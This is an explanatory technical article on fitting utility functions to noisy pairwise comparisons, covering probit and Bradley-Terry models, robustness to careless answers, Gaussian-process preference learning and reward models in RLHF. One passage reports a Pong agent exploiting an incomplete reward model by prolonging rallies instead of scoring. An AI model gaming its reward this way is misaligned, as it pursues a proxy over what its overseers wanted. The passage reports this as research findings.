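# Learning a utility function from noisy pairwise comparisons, and how comparison errors move the learned optimum

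## What does it mean to learn a utility from "which is better" answers?

Preference learning is the part of statistics and machine learning that infers what people value from their choices. In its most common form, a person sees two options, such as two chair designs or two chatbot answers, and picks the better one. Each choice is a *pairwise comparison*. From many comparisons, an analyst estimates a number for every option, higher for options the person likes more, and uses those numbers to choose an option or train a machine.

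That number is the option's *latent utility*, written u(x) for an option x and called latent because nobody observes it directly. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, base the idea on a theorem that the economist Gérard Debreu published in 1954. The theorem shows that some utility function reproduces a person's preferences if those preferences follow certain consistency rules. Two rules are enough for a finite set of options. The person never calls x better than y and also y better than x. And if x is not better than z, and z is not better than y, then x is not better than y. People break both rules fairly often, so the models used in practice assume that a person perceives each option's utility with some noise and picks the option that seems higher at that moment.

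The approach goes back to 1927, when the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, showed how to place handwriting specimens or children's drawings on a scale of excellence using only judgements of "better" and "worse". In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published what is now called the Bradley-Terry model, which replaced Thurstone's Gaussian curve with a logistic one. Ernst Zermelo had studied the same model in the 1920s to rate players in tournaments. These models gave each item a separate number. Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, instead treated utility as a smooth function of an option's features. Their prior was a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over such functions. An analyst could then estimate the utility of options that nobody had compared. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep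 Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players on people's comparisons of short video clips. Developers of large language models later adopted the technique, calling it reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### Why ask for comparisons and not scores?

In principle, a score contains more information than a comparison. A rating from 0 to 100 can take about a hundred values, while a comparison carries one bit, and sorting the ratings recovers the comparisons. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested whether this argument holds for human judges. They ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, with 100 people in each. They randomly assigned participants to either give numbers or pick the larger of two items, then converted the numbers into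 comparisons and counted the errors in both groups.

| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Age from a photograph | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
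| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

The last two tasks have no true answer, so "error" there means disagreement between participants. Comparing did better in every row, though only slightly for taglines, and some of the time saved comes from one comparison replacing two questions. The most likely explanation is that people find it easier to compare two things directly than to score each one and subtract.

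Scores are also hard to calibrate, because one judge's 4 is another judge's 3, and the same judge may drift over an afternoon. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) describes a rating study of images from seven sessions in which the researchers had to run eight more experiments to put the sessions on one scale.

More recent evidence from expert judges points the same way. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 specialists judge 150 Chinese paintings both by rating them from 1 to 5 and by comparing pairs. The specialists' agreement, measured by Kendall's W (1 when all rankings coincide), was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. They gave far more comparisons than ratings (45,900 against 3,750), which alone could have explained the gap, but comparisons still produced more agreement when Zhao and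 colleagues equalised the number of judgements.

Shah and colleagues found that estimation error depends on the number of items and answers in the same way for comparisons and ratings. The better choice therefore depends on how noisy each kind of answer is, and comparisons are better only if their noise is low enough to make up for giving less information. The researchers recommend first trying both methods on a few questions with known answers. Comparisons also leave the scale without a fixed zero or unit, so Zhao and colleagues still needed some ratings to determine whether a painting deserved a 3 or a 4. Someone who only wants to find the best painting doesn't need ratings.

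### One person, one room

An invented example gives these ideas numbers. Suppose one person is choosing the temperature of a room, and her true utility for x degrees Celsius is

u(x) = −(x − 20)²/8.

The curve peaks at 20°, so 20° is the *maximiser*, the option with the highest utility. The *utility gap* between two options is the difference u(x) − u(y). Since u(20) = 0 and u(24) = −16/8 = −2, the gap between 20° and 24° is 2. The *regret* of a choice is the true utility she loses when it is made instead of the best one. Setting the thermostat to 24° has a regret of 2, and setting it to 21° has a regret of only 0.125.

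Her impressions are noisy. Each time she considers a temperature, her sense of its utility is off by a random amount with standard deviation σ, the *noise level*. A comparison involves two such impressions, and if their errors are independent, the difference between them has standard deviation √2σ. Let that be 1, so that σ is about 0.71. For Gaussian noise Chu and Ghahramani give the probability that she prefers x to y as

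P(x preferred to y) = Φ((u(x) − u(y)) / √2σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The formula measures how often the noise is too small to reverse the gap. Here √2σ = 1, so the probability is simply Φ of the gap.

| 20° against | Utility gap | Probability that she prefers 20° | Wrong answers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24° | 2 | Φ(2) = 0.977 | 23 |
| 22° | 0.5 | Φ(0.5) = 0.69 | 309 |
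| 21° | 0.125 | Φ(0.125) = 0.55 | 450 |

She almost never mistakes 24° for the better temperature, but between 20° and 21° she does little better than chance. Her accuracy depends on the gap in utility between two settings, which can differ even when the gap in degrees is the same. The settings 22° and 24° are two degrees apart, as are 20° and 22°, but the utility curve is steeper between 22° and 24°, so their utility gap is larger, at 1.5, and she gets that pair right 93% of the time. The curve is flat near its top, so her comparisons between the best temperature and its neighbours are the least reliable, though mistakes there also lose the least utility.

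The formula depends only on the ratio of the utility gap to the noise. Adding 5 to every utility leaves the probabilities unchanged, and so does doubling both the utilities and the noise, so comparisons alone cannot determine the zero or the unit of the utility scale. The maximiser stays at 20° under either change, and a regret of 0.5 in this example means half a standard deviation of the noise in one comparison.

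### Errors that average out and errors that don't

The noise in the room example is *random error*, which averages out when the person repeats the comparison. If she compares 20° with 21° a thousand times, around 550 answers will favour 20°, and the majority is almost certain to be right. Thurstone noted that an observer judges the same pair differently on different occasions, and he built his law on this inconsistency.

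*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) examined how people want a chatbot to use what it remembers about them. Ten participants judged pairs of responses, then judged them again three days later. They favoured the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons; random answers would agree 50% of the time. Agreement was 73.9% when the first verdict was "much better" and 58.6% when it was "slightly better", as expected if small gaps are easier to reverse. We can estimate a rough error rate by assuming that every pair had the same gap and that nobody's taste changed in the three days. If a person picks the better response with probability p each time, the two answers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². This equals 0.68 when p = 0.8, which would make one answer in five wrong. The estimate is only indicative, because the sample is small and some participants may really have changed their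 minds.

*Systematic error* favours the same option each time. Suppose the person in the room makes all her comparisons in a winter coat that makes every setting feel two degrees warmer. She will judge 18° to be best. A thousand more answers will make the analyst surer of 18° but leave the regret at 0.5. The analyst can't detect the error from the answers alone, because they can be perfectly consistent with one another.

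Thurstone saw a version of this danger too, and thought it safe to pool a group's judgements so long as the group was not split by prejudices for or against particular elements of a specimen. He also described a shared error that does little harm, in which a judge in a generous mood sees both specimens as better than usual. The mood would fully affect a score but largely cancels in a comparison, which is one more reason to prefer comparisons.

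### From answers to a choice

Whatever the application, the work has three steps:

1. Collect comparisons.
2. Fit a utility function that makes the recorded answers likely.
3. Pick the option with the highest fitted utility (the learned maximiser), or train a system towards it.

In the room example, the third step is setting the thermostat. In RLHF, the fitted utility is a *reward model*, a neural network trained on comparisons to assign a utility score to an AI system's behaviour. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the training as logistic regression on differences in reward and calls the result a proxy for what people want rather than an absolute measurement of it.

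Developers use the reward model in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, they adjust the system so that it produces high-scoring behaviour more often. In best-of-N sampling, they leave the system unchanged, have it write N answers, and return the one with the highest score. Christiano and colleagues used reinforcement learning. Their human judges compared pairs of clips one to two seconds long and took three to five seconds on average to answer. From 900 such comparisons, gathered in under an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips without anyone having written down a reward for them.

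Errors affect the third step very differently from the second. Take the ten whole-degree settings from 20° to 29°, which make 45 pairs. One fitted utility correctly puts 20° on top but reverses the true order of the other nine settings. It ranks only 9 of the 45 pairs correctly, or 20%, but its maximiser is correct, so the regret is zero. A second fitted utility orders everything correctly except that it places 29° above all the rest. It ranks 36 pairs correctly, or 80%, but it sets the thermostat to 29°, with a regret of 81/8, or about 10. The second utility is far better by the usual test of a fit, the share of pairs ranked correctly, but the first chooses the better temperature.

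The example is extreme, but theorists have found the same gap in realistic settings. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that a reward model can misrank very few typical pairs of answers and still lead to a large loss in expected true reward. They add that true reward may be the wrong measure when people only ever supply comparisons. They show that if the aim is instead to win as many comparisons as possible against the original system's answers, best-of-N does well when the ranking error is small and N is well chosen. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, object to the usual accuracy measure because it counts every misranked pair alike. In their analysis of reinforcement learning, a wrong score for an answer that the system hardly ever produces does almost no harm. Some errors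 even help, because scoring a mediocre answer too low can keep the training from getting stuck on it.

Christiano and colleagues encountered the harmful kind of reward-model error when training an agent to play the video game Pong. In one variant, they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, when the agent still played badly, and then trained it against the fixed reward model. The model had captured only part of the true reward. In some runs the agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. The early clips contained little of the play the agent later discovered, so the comparisons could not correct the model there. Their remedy was to keep collecting comparisons as the agent improved, so that people also judged the new behaviour that training was producing.

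## How do the probit and Bradley-Terry models turn noise into a probability?

Both models use Thurstone's account of a comparison, in which a person perceives each option's utility with some random error and picks the option that seems better. They differ only in the distribution of the errors, which is Gaussian in the probit model and Gumbel, a slightly lopsided distribution, in the Bradley-Terry model. Each distribution gives a *link function*, which turns the utility gap between two options into the probability of preferring the first.

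### Gaussian errors give the probit curve

The impression of x is u(x) + e₁ and the impression of y is u(y) + e₂, where the errors e₁ and e₂ are independent and Gaussian, each with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

1. The person prefers x when u(x) + e₁ > u(y) + e₂.
2. Rearranged, this condition is e₂ − e₁ < u(x) − u(y). So x wins unless the errors favour y by more than the utility gap.
3. The difference between two independent Gaussian errors is also Gaussian, with mean zero. Its variance is the sum of the two variances, σ² + σ² = 2σ², so its standard deviation is √2σ.
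4. Dividing both sides by √2σ leaves a standard Gaussian variable on the left. Such a variable falls below a number z with probability Φ(z), and therefore

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((u(x) − u(y)) / √2σ).

Below, z stands for the standardised gap, (u(x) − u(y)) / √2σ.

*Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) analyses the answers of 303 students in Vienna who compared six foreign universities as places to spend a semester. With √2σ set to 1, the fitted utilities are 0.982 for London and 0.561 for Paris. The gap is 0.421, so the model predicts that a student prefers London with probability Φ(0.421) = 0.66. Among the students, 186 preferred London, 91 preferred Paris and 26 had no preference. If the undecided students are split evenly, London's share is also 0.66. For London against Stockholm, the model gives 0.84 and the observed share is 0.86. The model fits all 15 pairs with only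 six utilities, so this close agreement was not guaranteed.

### Gumbel errors give the logistic curve

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects more than a dozen derivations of the Bradley-Terry formula. The one closest to Thurstone's account is from Thompson and Singh (1967), who assumed that an impression results from many small stimuli. If the impression is the average of those stimuli, it is approximately Gaussian, which leads to the probit. If it is the strongest of them, it follows an extreme-value distribution, which for many common kinds of stimuli is the Gumbel, a bell shape with a longer right tail.

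A Gumbel error with scale s falls below t with probability exp(−e^(−t/s)). To shorten the algebra, let a = e^(u(x)/s) and b = e^(u(y)/s).

1. The impression of x falls below t with probability exp(−a·e^(−t/s)), and the impression of y with probability exp(−b·e^(−t/s)).
2. If the impression of x takes the value t, then x wins when the impression of y is below t. The overall probability is the density of x's impression at t, times the probability that y's impression is below t, integrated over all t.
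3. With the substitution w = e^(−t/s), the integral becomes ∫ a·e^(−(a+b)w) dw from 0 to infinity, which equals a/(a + b).
4. Dividing top and bottom by a gives

P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(x) − u(y))/s)).

This is the Bradley-Terry model. In step 3, a and b can be read as the strengths of the two options, so an option twice as strong as its rival wins two times out of three. The skew in the errors cancels when one error is subtracted from the other, so the logistic curve is symmetric, like the probit curve.

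If we set s = √2σ/1.702, the curves differ by less than one percentage point at every gap. Their relative difference is large only in the tails.

| Utility gap, in units of √2σ | Wrong answers per million, probit | Wrong answers per million, logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 309,000 | 299,000 |
| 1 | 159,000 | 154,000 |
| 2 | 22,800 | 32,200 |
| 3 | 1,350 | 6,020 |
| 4 | 32 | 1,100 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 200 |

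An analyst would need thousands of answers about very unequal pairs to tell which curve is right. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two fitted models are usually very similar in practice, and *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) cites a 1992 study by Hal Stern that reached the same conclusion.

Researchers therefore often choose between the two models for convenience. The logistic curve has a simple closed formula, while Φ is an integral that a computer has to approximate. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) gives this as one reason for preferring Bradley-Terry, along with estimates nearly identical to Thurstone's. The probit suits Gaussian processes better. *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds* (Simpson and Gurevych, 2019) uses it because the probability of the next answer has an exact formula when the uncertainty about the two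 utilities is Gaussian. The logistic curve would have required a further approximation.

### What comparisons cannot reveal

Since comparisons determine neither the zero nor the unit of the utility scale, every analyst has to fix both by convention.

Analysts usually set the zero of the utility scale by making the utilities sum to zero or by giving one option a utility of zero. Cattelan uses Stockholm, the least popular university, as the reference. On Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on which of two language models gave the better answer, the operators multiply the Bradley-Terry scores by 400 and then shift them so that the reference model, Mixtral 8x7B, scores 1,114. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, use the same reference model but set its score to 0, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

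Because the utility scale has no fixed zero, an analyst can't distinguish between two students who give identical answers, even if one would enjoy all six universities and the other would hate them all. For the same reason, an analyst can't put the results of two separate studies on one scale unless at least one option appears in both.

Conventions for the unit vary more and are easier to overlook. Simpson and Gurevych set σ² to 0.5, which makes √2σ equal to 1. With the noise fixed this way, more random answers lead to fitted utilities that are closer together. Meta sets σ to 1 in the probit likelihood of BoTorch, its open-source optimisation library, so √2σ is 1.41. The library's logistic version has s = 1. A fitted utility gap of 1 means that the better option is chosen 84% of the time in Simpson and Gurevych's convention, 76% in BoTorch's probit version and 73% in its logistic version.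 Anyone who compares utilities from different programs has to convert them first.

Someone who hardly cares about the temperature and answers carefully can produce the same record of comparisons as someone who cares a great deal and answers carelessly. The fitted utilities give both people the same best temperature, but because the utilities have no unit, they cannot show how much either person would suffer from a wrong one. Comparisons do determine the size of the utility gaps relative to the noise, which is what an analyst estimates when tuning σ.

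### Noisy impressions or forced guesses

Benavoli and Azzimonti give two readings of the probit formula. The first is the derivation above, with noise on each option. The second goes back to the psychologist Duncan Luce, who proposed in 1956 that people cannot discern small differences in utility. In his model, people state a preference only when the utility gap exceeds a threshold, the *just noticeable difference*, and otherwise report no noticeable difference. If forced to choose anyway, they will sometimes choose wrongly. Benavoli and Azzimonti give the probability of a correct forced choice as Φ((u(x) − u(y))/σ). Here σ, like Luce's threshold, describes the imprecision of the whole comparison, and it equals √2 times the σ on each option in the first reading.

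The Vienna students could answer "no preference", so their answers give some direct evidence about discernment. Cattelan fits a probit model with a threshold and estimates the threshold at 0.153 on the scale where √2σ is 1. For London against Paris, the fitted probabilities are 0.61 for London, 0.11 for no preference and 0.28 for Paris. The actual shares were 0.61, 0.09 and 0.30.

The two readings give the same curve for a single comparison. They differ when an option appears in several comparisons and the person carries the same impression of it from one to the next. Suppose x, y and w are equally good. If every answer is a separate forced guess, x beats both of the others with probability ½ × ½ = ¼. If the person forms one noisy impression of each option and keeps it, x beats both whenever its impression is the highest of the three, which has probability ⅓. This probability is higher because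 a lucky impression of x helps it in both comparisons.

Benavoli and Azzimonti tested how much this matters by simulating 80 comparisons among the 16 whole-degree temperatures from 10° to 25°. They drew one error for each temperature and kept it throughout, as if draughts had disturbed the person's sense of that temperature. The errors were therefore systematic, and a model that treated every answer as a separate guess reproduced them as though they were real preferences. Its utility curve was wrong, and its stated uncertainty was too small.

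### How hard does one surprising answer pull?

To fit a utility function, an analyst works with the logarithm of each answer's probability, because the logarithms of independent answers add up. Each answer pulls the fitted gap in its own favour, and the strength of the pull is the slope of the log probability. For the probit, the slope with respect to z is

φ(z)/Φ(z),

where φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z. Chu and Ghahramani give the same expression divided by √2σ, which is the pull on the utility itself. For the logistic curve with the scale chosen above, the pull is 1.702 × (1 − P), where P is the fitted probability of the answer the person gave.

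| Recorded answer | z | Probit pull | Logistic pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with a fitted gap of 2 | 2 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Concerns a tie | 0 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Contradicts a gap of 1 | −1 | 1.53 | 1.44 |
| Contradicts a gap of 2 | −2 | 2.37 | 1.65 |
| Contradicts a gap of 3 | −3 | 3.28 | 1.69 |
| Contradicts a gap of 5 | −5 | 5.19 | 1.70 |
| Contradicts a gap of 8 | −8 | 8.12 | 1.70 |

When an answer contradicts the fitted utility gap, its pull on the fit grows without limit under the probit, roughly in proportion to the gap, but never exceeds 1.702 under the logistic model. The difference comes from the Gaussian's thin tail. Under the probit, an answer against a gap of 5 is so improbable that narrowing the gap even slightly makes the data much more probable. The logistic tail is thicker, so such an answer is less improbable, and narrowing the gap raises its probability by a smaller factor.

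Suppose the analyst in the room example knows the shape of the utility curve but not the location of its peak. The person compares 19° with 21° a hundred times and splits her answers evenly, so the fitted peak is at 20°, the true value. She then presses the wrong button once and records a preference for 28° over 20°, although the utility of 20° is higher by 8. This mistake moves the fitted peak to 20.8° under the probit and 20.2° under the logistic link. The regret is small in both cases (0.08 and 0.004), but the probit shift is more than four times as large. The shift may be smaller in software. Meta's BoTorch limits z in its probit likelihood to between −3 and 3 for numerical stability, which also limits the pull of any one answer to 3.28.

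Careless answers are therefore most harmful on easy questions. When the fitted gap is 3, a correct answer has a probit pull of only 0.004 and a slip has a pull of 3.28 in the opposite direction, so it takes about 740 correct answers to balance one slip. With the logistic link, it takes about 165. An analyst who expects careless answers has reason to prefer the logistic link and to ask fewer questions with obvious answers, since correct answers to them add little information.

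However, the logistic link only partly protects against mistaken answers. Suppose two options have a true gap of 5, and the analyst has only 100 answers about them, one of which is a slip. To fit the observed share of 99%, the probit estimates a gap of 2.33 and the logistic a gap of 2.70, so both lose about half of the true gap. *Robust discrete choice models with t-distributed kernel errors* (2020) describes both links as lacking robustness to aberrant or misreported answers. It replaces the Gaussian errors with draws from a t-distribution, which has heavier tails than either the Gaussian or the logistic. With that link, the influence of an answer that contradicts the estimated gap eventually shrinks towards zero as the gap grows. A lapse rate, which allows for a fixed share of random answers, has a similar effect.

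*On a class of binary regression models and their robust estimation* (2025) applies a stricter test of robustness, which in effect requires the pull multiplied by the size of the gap to stay bounded. The logistic link fails this test too, because a constant pull multiplied by a growing gap grows without bound.

An error in one pair's probability can also distort the prediction for another pair. Under Bradley-Terry, the odds of x against w are the odds of x against y multiplied by the odds of y against w. If x beats y 99% of the time and y beats w 1% of the time, x and w are equally likely to win. If the first figure rises to 99.5%, the model predicts that x beats w 67% of the time. The same change under the probit gives 60%, so Bradley-Terry is more fragile by this measure. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) identifies this kind of sensitivity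 in the Bradley-Terry model and concludes that representing very strong preferences trades off against keeping the model robust.

The top place in a ranking can depend on very few answers, even under the logistic link. Huang and colleagues searched the Chatbot Arena votes for the small set whose removal would do the most to reverse the order of two models' scores, removed it, and refitted the scores. Dropping 0.003% of the votes changed which model ranked first. Those votes may have been sincere, since a few votes can decide the order when the leading scores are close. Rankings from MT-bench, a smaller test with expert judges and carefully written prompts, were notably more stable.

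### What the formulas assume

Apart from the shape of the errors, both formulas carry four assumptions.

- One utility function governs all the answers. Both models then imply that if x usually beats y and y usually beats w, x beats w at least as often as the more lopsided of those two pairs. In the room, 20° beats 22° 69% of the time and 22° beats 24° 93% of the time, so 20° has to beat 24° at least 93% of the time (the formula gives 97.7%). Cattelan notes that people can violate this rule systematically when different aspects of the options prevail in different comparisons. Pooling people with different tastes also breaks the assumption: the Vienna students who knew French leaned towards Paris.
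- The noise is equally large for every option. Comparisons can only partly test this, because they depend on the noise in differences. Cattelan gives an example with three options whose errors have variances of 0.75, 1.5 and 1.25 and are partly correlated. Every difference has a variance of 2, exactly as if the three errors were independent with a variance of 1, so the two cases produce identical probabilities.
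- The answers are independent of one another once the utilities are given. This lets the analyst multiply their probabilities. It is doubtful whenever one person answers many questions about the same options, as each Vienna student did, and the simulation with draughts shows the kind of false confidence that can follow.
- The position of an option makes no difference. Both curves are symmetric, so the probability of preferring x to y and the probability of preferring y to x add up to 1, whichever option the person sees first. If people favour the first option, the analyst can add a constant to its side of the utility gap, as sports statisticians do for the home team. A constant of 0.2 in units of √2σ would make two equally good options split 58 to 42 in favour of the one shown first.

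## How is a utility function fitted to the answers?

To fit a utility function, an analyst looks for utilities that make the recorded answers likely under the probit or Bradley-Terry formula. For a few options, this takes some lines of arithmetic. For many options, including ones that nobody has compared, the analyst also needs an assumption about how utility varies from one option to the next. In a Gaussian process, that assumption is an explicit prior, while in a neural network it is implicit in the design and training.

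### Three options by hand

Suppose a person compares three chairs, A, B and C, ten times per pair. A beats B 7 times, B beats C 7 times, and A beats C 9 times. Under the probit model, applying the inverse of Φ to each share of wins gives a z-score, which estimates the utility gap in units of √2σ. A share of 0.7 gives 0.524, and a share of 0.9 gives 1.282.

The three z-scores don't quite fit together. The steps from A to B and from B to C add up to 1.05, but the direct comparison of A with C gives 1.28. The analyst therefore picks the utilities with the smallest squared errors. A's lead over B and B's lead over C rest on identical results, so the two spacings are equal. If each is d, the sum of squared errors is

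2(d − 0.524)² + (2d − 1.282)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives 3d = 0.524 + 1.282, so d is about 0.60. With B at zero, A has a utility of 0.60 and C has −0.60.

| Pair | Recorded wins | z-score | Fitted gap | Wins the fit predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 7 of 10 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 7.3 of 10 |
| B over C | 7 of 10 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 7.3 of 10 |
| A over C | 9 of 10 | 1.28 | 1.20 | 8.9 of 10 |

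This method gives all three z-scores equal weight, although the one from 9 wins in 10 is less precise (its standard error is about 0.54, against 0.42 for the others). It also fails if A beats C all ten times, because the z-score of 100% is infinite.

Maximum likelihood avoids the conversion to z-scores by picking the utilities that make the recorded answers most probable. For the chairs, it gives a spacing of 0.59. But it still has no finite solution when one option wins all its comparisons, because a larger gap always makes that record more probable. A prior removes this problem. If two options each have a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 (in units of √2σ), and one beats the other ten times out of ten, the most probable gap is 1.76. The fit predicts that the winner would win 96% of further comparisons.

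### A prior over smooth curves

The prior for the chairs treats each option separately, so it can't help with a chair that nobody has compared. Chu and Ghahramani's Gaussian-process prior can, because it assumes that similar options have similar utilities. Before any answers arrive, the utilities have a joint Gaussian distribution with mean zero. In the simplest version, the covariance between the utilities of x and y is

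K(x, y) = exp(−κ(x − y)²/2).

The parameter κ determines how quickly the similarity fades with distance. In the room example, κ = ¼ gives a correlation of 0.88 between settings one degree apart, 0.61 at two degrees, 0.14 at four and almost zero at eight.

Let f be the list of utilities of the compared options, and let Σ be the matrix of their prior covariances. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the answers, which gives the *posterior*, the distribution of f in light of the data. Chu and Ghahramani find its peak by minimising

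S(f) = −[ln Φ(z₁) + … + ln Φ(z_m)] + ½ fᵀΣ⁻¹f,

where z_k is the standardised gap between the winner and the loser of comparison k. The bracketed part penalises utilities that make the recorded answers improbable. The last part penalises utilities that are far from zero, and especially large differences between similar options.

S is convex: it curves upwards in every direction and has only one minimum. Each −ln Φ(z) curves upwards because an answer's pull, φ(z)/Φ(z), weakens steadily as the fitted gap moves in its favour. Each z_k is a scaled difference between two utilities, so the sum is also convex in the utilities, and the prior adds a quadratic term that curves upwards in every direction. A computer can therefore start from any guess and move downhill to the same fit. BoTorch's code for this method, *Preference Learning with Gaussian Process*, starts from each option's count of wins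 with a little random variation. The library fixes σ at 1, so the code adjusts the variance of the prior instead.

The smallest possible example shows how the fit spreads from compared options to others. Suppose the only answer so far is that 20° is better than 24°, with κ = ¼ and √2σ = 1. The answer pulls the fitted gap upwards and the prior pulls it back towards zero. They balance at a gap of 0.71, where the answer's pull is 0.41. The fitted utility of any temperature x is then

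0.41 × (K(x, 20) − K(x, 24)).

A temperature gains utility by being close to the winner and loses utility by being close to the loser.

| Temperature | 10° | 18° | 19° | 20° | 21° | 22° | 23° | 24° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted utility | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.00 | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The formula has the same form with more answers. Each compared option has a net pull from its wins and losses, and the utility of x is the sum of those pulls, each weighted by how similar x is to that option.

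The minimum of S doesn't show how certain the fit is. Chu and Ghahramani estimate the uncertainty with the *Laplace approximation*, which replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on its peak. The Gaussian is narrow where S curves sharply and wide where S is flat. The probability that the person prefers x to y is then

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(2σ² + v)),

where μ is the fitted utility and v is the remaining variance of the gap between x and y. Uncertainty moves the prediction towards 50%. The fitted gap between 19° and 23° is 0.57, which would give 19° a 72% chance of winning if the gap were known exactly. Since v is still 1.23 after a single answer, the chance is only 65%.

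The computing time grows with the cube of the number of distinct options. Asking about the same options again adds little computing time, but a study with many thousands of distinct options needs further approximations.

### Why the exact posterior is lopsided

The Laplace approximation is symmetric, but comparisons produce a skewed posterior. In the example with one answer, the prior for the gap between 20° and 24° is a bell curve centred on zero with a variance of 1.73. Bayes' rule multiplies this curve by the Gaussian cumulative curve Φ(gap/√2σ). This leaves most of the right side intact and shrinks the left side, where 24° would be the better setting. Statisticians call the resulting distribution a *skew Gaussian*.

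Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2020), in *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes*, prove that with a Gaussian-process prior and the probit likelihood, the exact posterior is a skew Gaussian process for any number of comparisons. The utilities of any set of options then have a joint skew Gaussian distribution. In the proof, they represent each answer as a row of numbers with +1 for the winner, −1 for the loser and 0 for everything else, which turns the product of all the Φ terms into a single multivariate Gaussian probability. The result also covers studies that mix comparisons with yes-or-no observations. For example, a factory might compare the quality of its products and also record which machine settings yield no product. Benavoli and Azzimonti point out that the logistic link has no such closed form.

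Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga conclude that the Laplace approximation is usually very poor. Takeno and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Practical Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Skew Gaussian Processes*, explain that the posterior's peak can lie far from its mean when the noise is small. They also examined *expectation propagation*, which chooses a Gaussian by matching means and variances rather than locating the peak. It estimated the mean utilities well but the probabilities of future answers badly.

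The single answer about 20° and 24° is enough to reproduce both problems. The table gives the estimated gap and the probability that the person would give the same answer if asked again.

| Method | Gap, √2σ = 1 | Same answer, √2σ = 1 | Gap, √2σ = 0.1 | Same answer, √2σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace approximation | 0.71 | 69% | 0.26 | 70% |
| Expectation propagation | 0.84 | 72% | 1.05 | 90% |
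| Exact posterior | 0.84 | 72% | 1.05 | 97% |

The three methods nearly agree when the noise is large. With little noise, the answer is almost certainly right but gives little information about the size of the gap. The posterior is then close to the right half of a bell curve, with its peak near zero and most of its mass further out. Laplace centres its Gaussian near that peak, so it gives 24° a substantial chance of being better. Expectation propagation finds the correct mean, but its symmetric curve still puts too much probability below zero.

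The skew fades as noisy answers about the same options accumulate. It matters more in preferential Bayesian optimisation, where a program searches for the best option by asking for one comparison at a time, because it often has only one or two answers about each option.

### Sampling from the exact posterior

The exact posterior has a known formula, but its averages are hard to calculate directly, so analysts draw random utility curves from it. Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga's method amounts to two steps:

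1. Draw a perceived gap (the true gap plus noise) for every comparison, on the condition that each gap has the sign the person reported.
2. Draw a utility curve that fits those gaps, using the ordinary Gaussian formulas for numerical data.

After thousands of repetitions, the average of the curves estimates the posterior mean, and the share of curves that are higher at x than at y estimates the probability that x is truly better.

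Step 1 is the difficult one. If a program draws gaps freely and discards every set with a wrong sign, its running time grows exponentially with the number of comparisons. Benavoli and colleagues therefore use linear elliptical slice sampling. The program draws an ellipse through the current set of gaps and a new random draw, calculates which parts of the ellipse satisfy all the conditions, and picks a point from those parts. It never discards a draw, and it can reuse the same gaps for every new option.

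In their tests, optimisation with the exact posterior found good options in fewer comparisons and less computing time than optimisation with the Laplace approximation. Takeno and colleagues report that Gibbs sampling, which redraws one variable at a time, is about three times faster still, but that sampling time could still be a bottleneck. *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning* (2026) still uses the ordinary Gaussian-process prior. It derives an exact form of one rule for choosing the next comparison and leaves the skew version to future work.

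A poor approximation doesn't necessarily move the learned maximiser. With one answer, all three methods give the same utility curve up to a scaling factor, so the peak is in the same place. With several answers, the curves can differ in shape and peak in different places. The approximation matters more directly when a program uses the probabilities themselves, for instance to decide which pair to ask about.

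### Fitting a neural reward model

In RLHF, developers keep the likelihood, normally with the logistic link, but replace the Gaussian process with a neural reward model, r(x). The loss for one comparison is

−ln [1 / (1 + e^(−(r(winner) − r(loser))))],

which is the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability with s = 1. It is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal, 0.13 when the winner leads by 2 and 2.13 when the winner trails by 2. At each training step, the program computes both rewards and adjusts the network's weights to increase the difference between winner and loser. The strength of the adjustment is the logistic pull described earlier.

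For a language model, both options in a comparison are usually responses to the same prompt. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to one prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so the comparisons don't determine whether a response to one prompt is better than a response to a different prompt.

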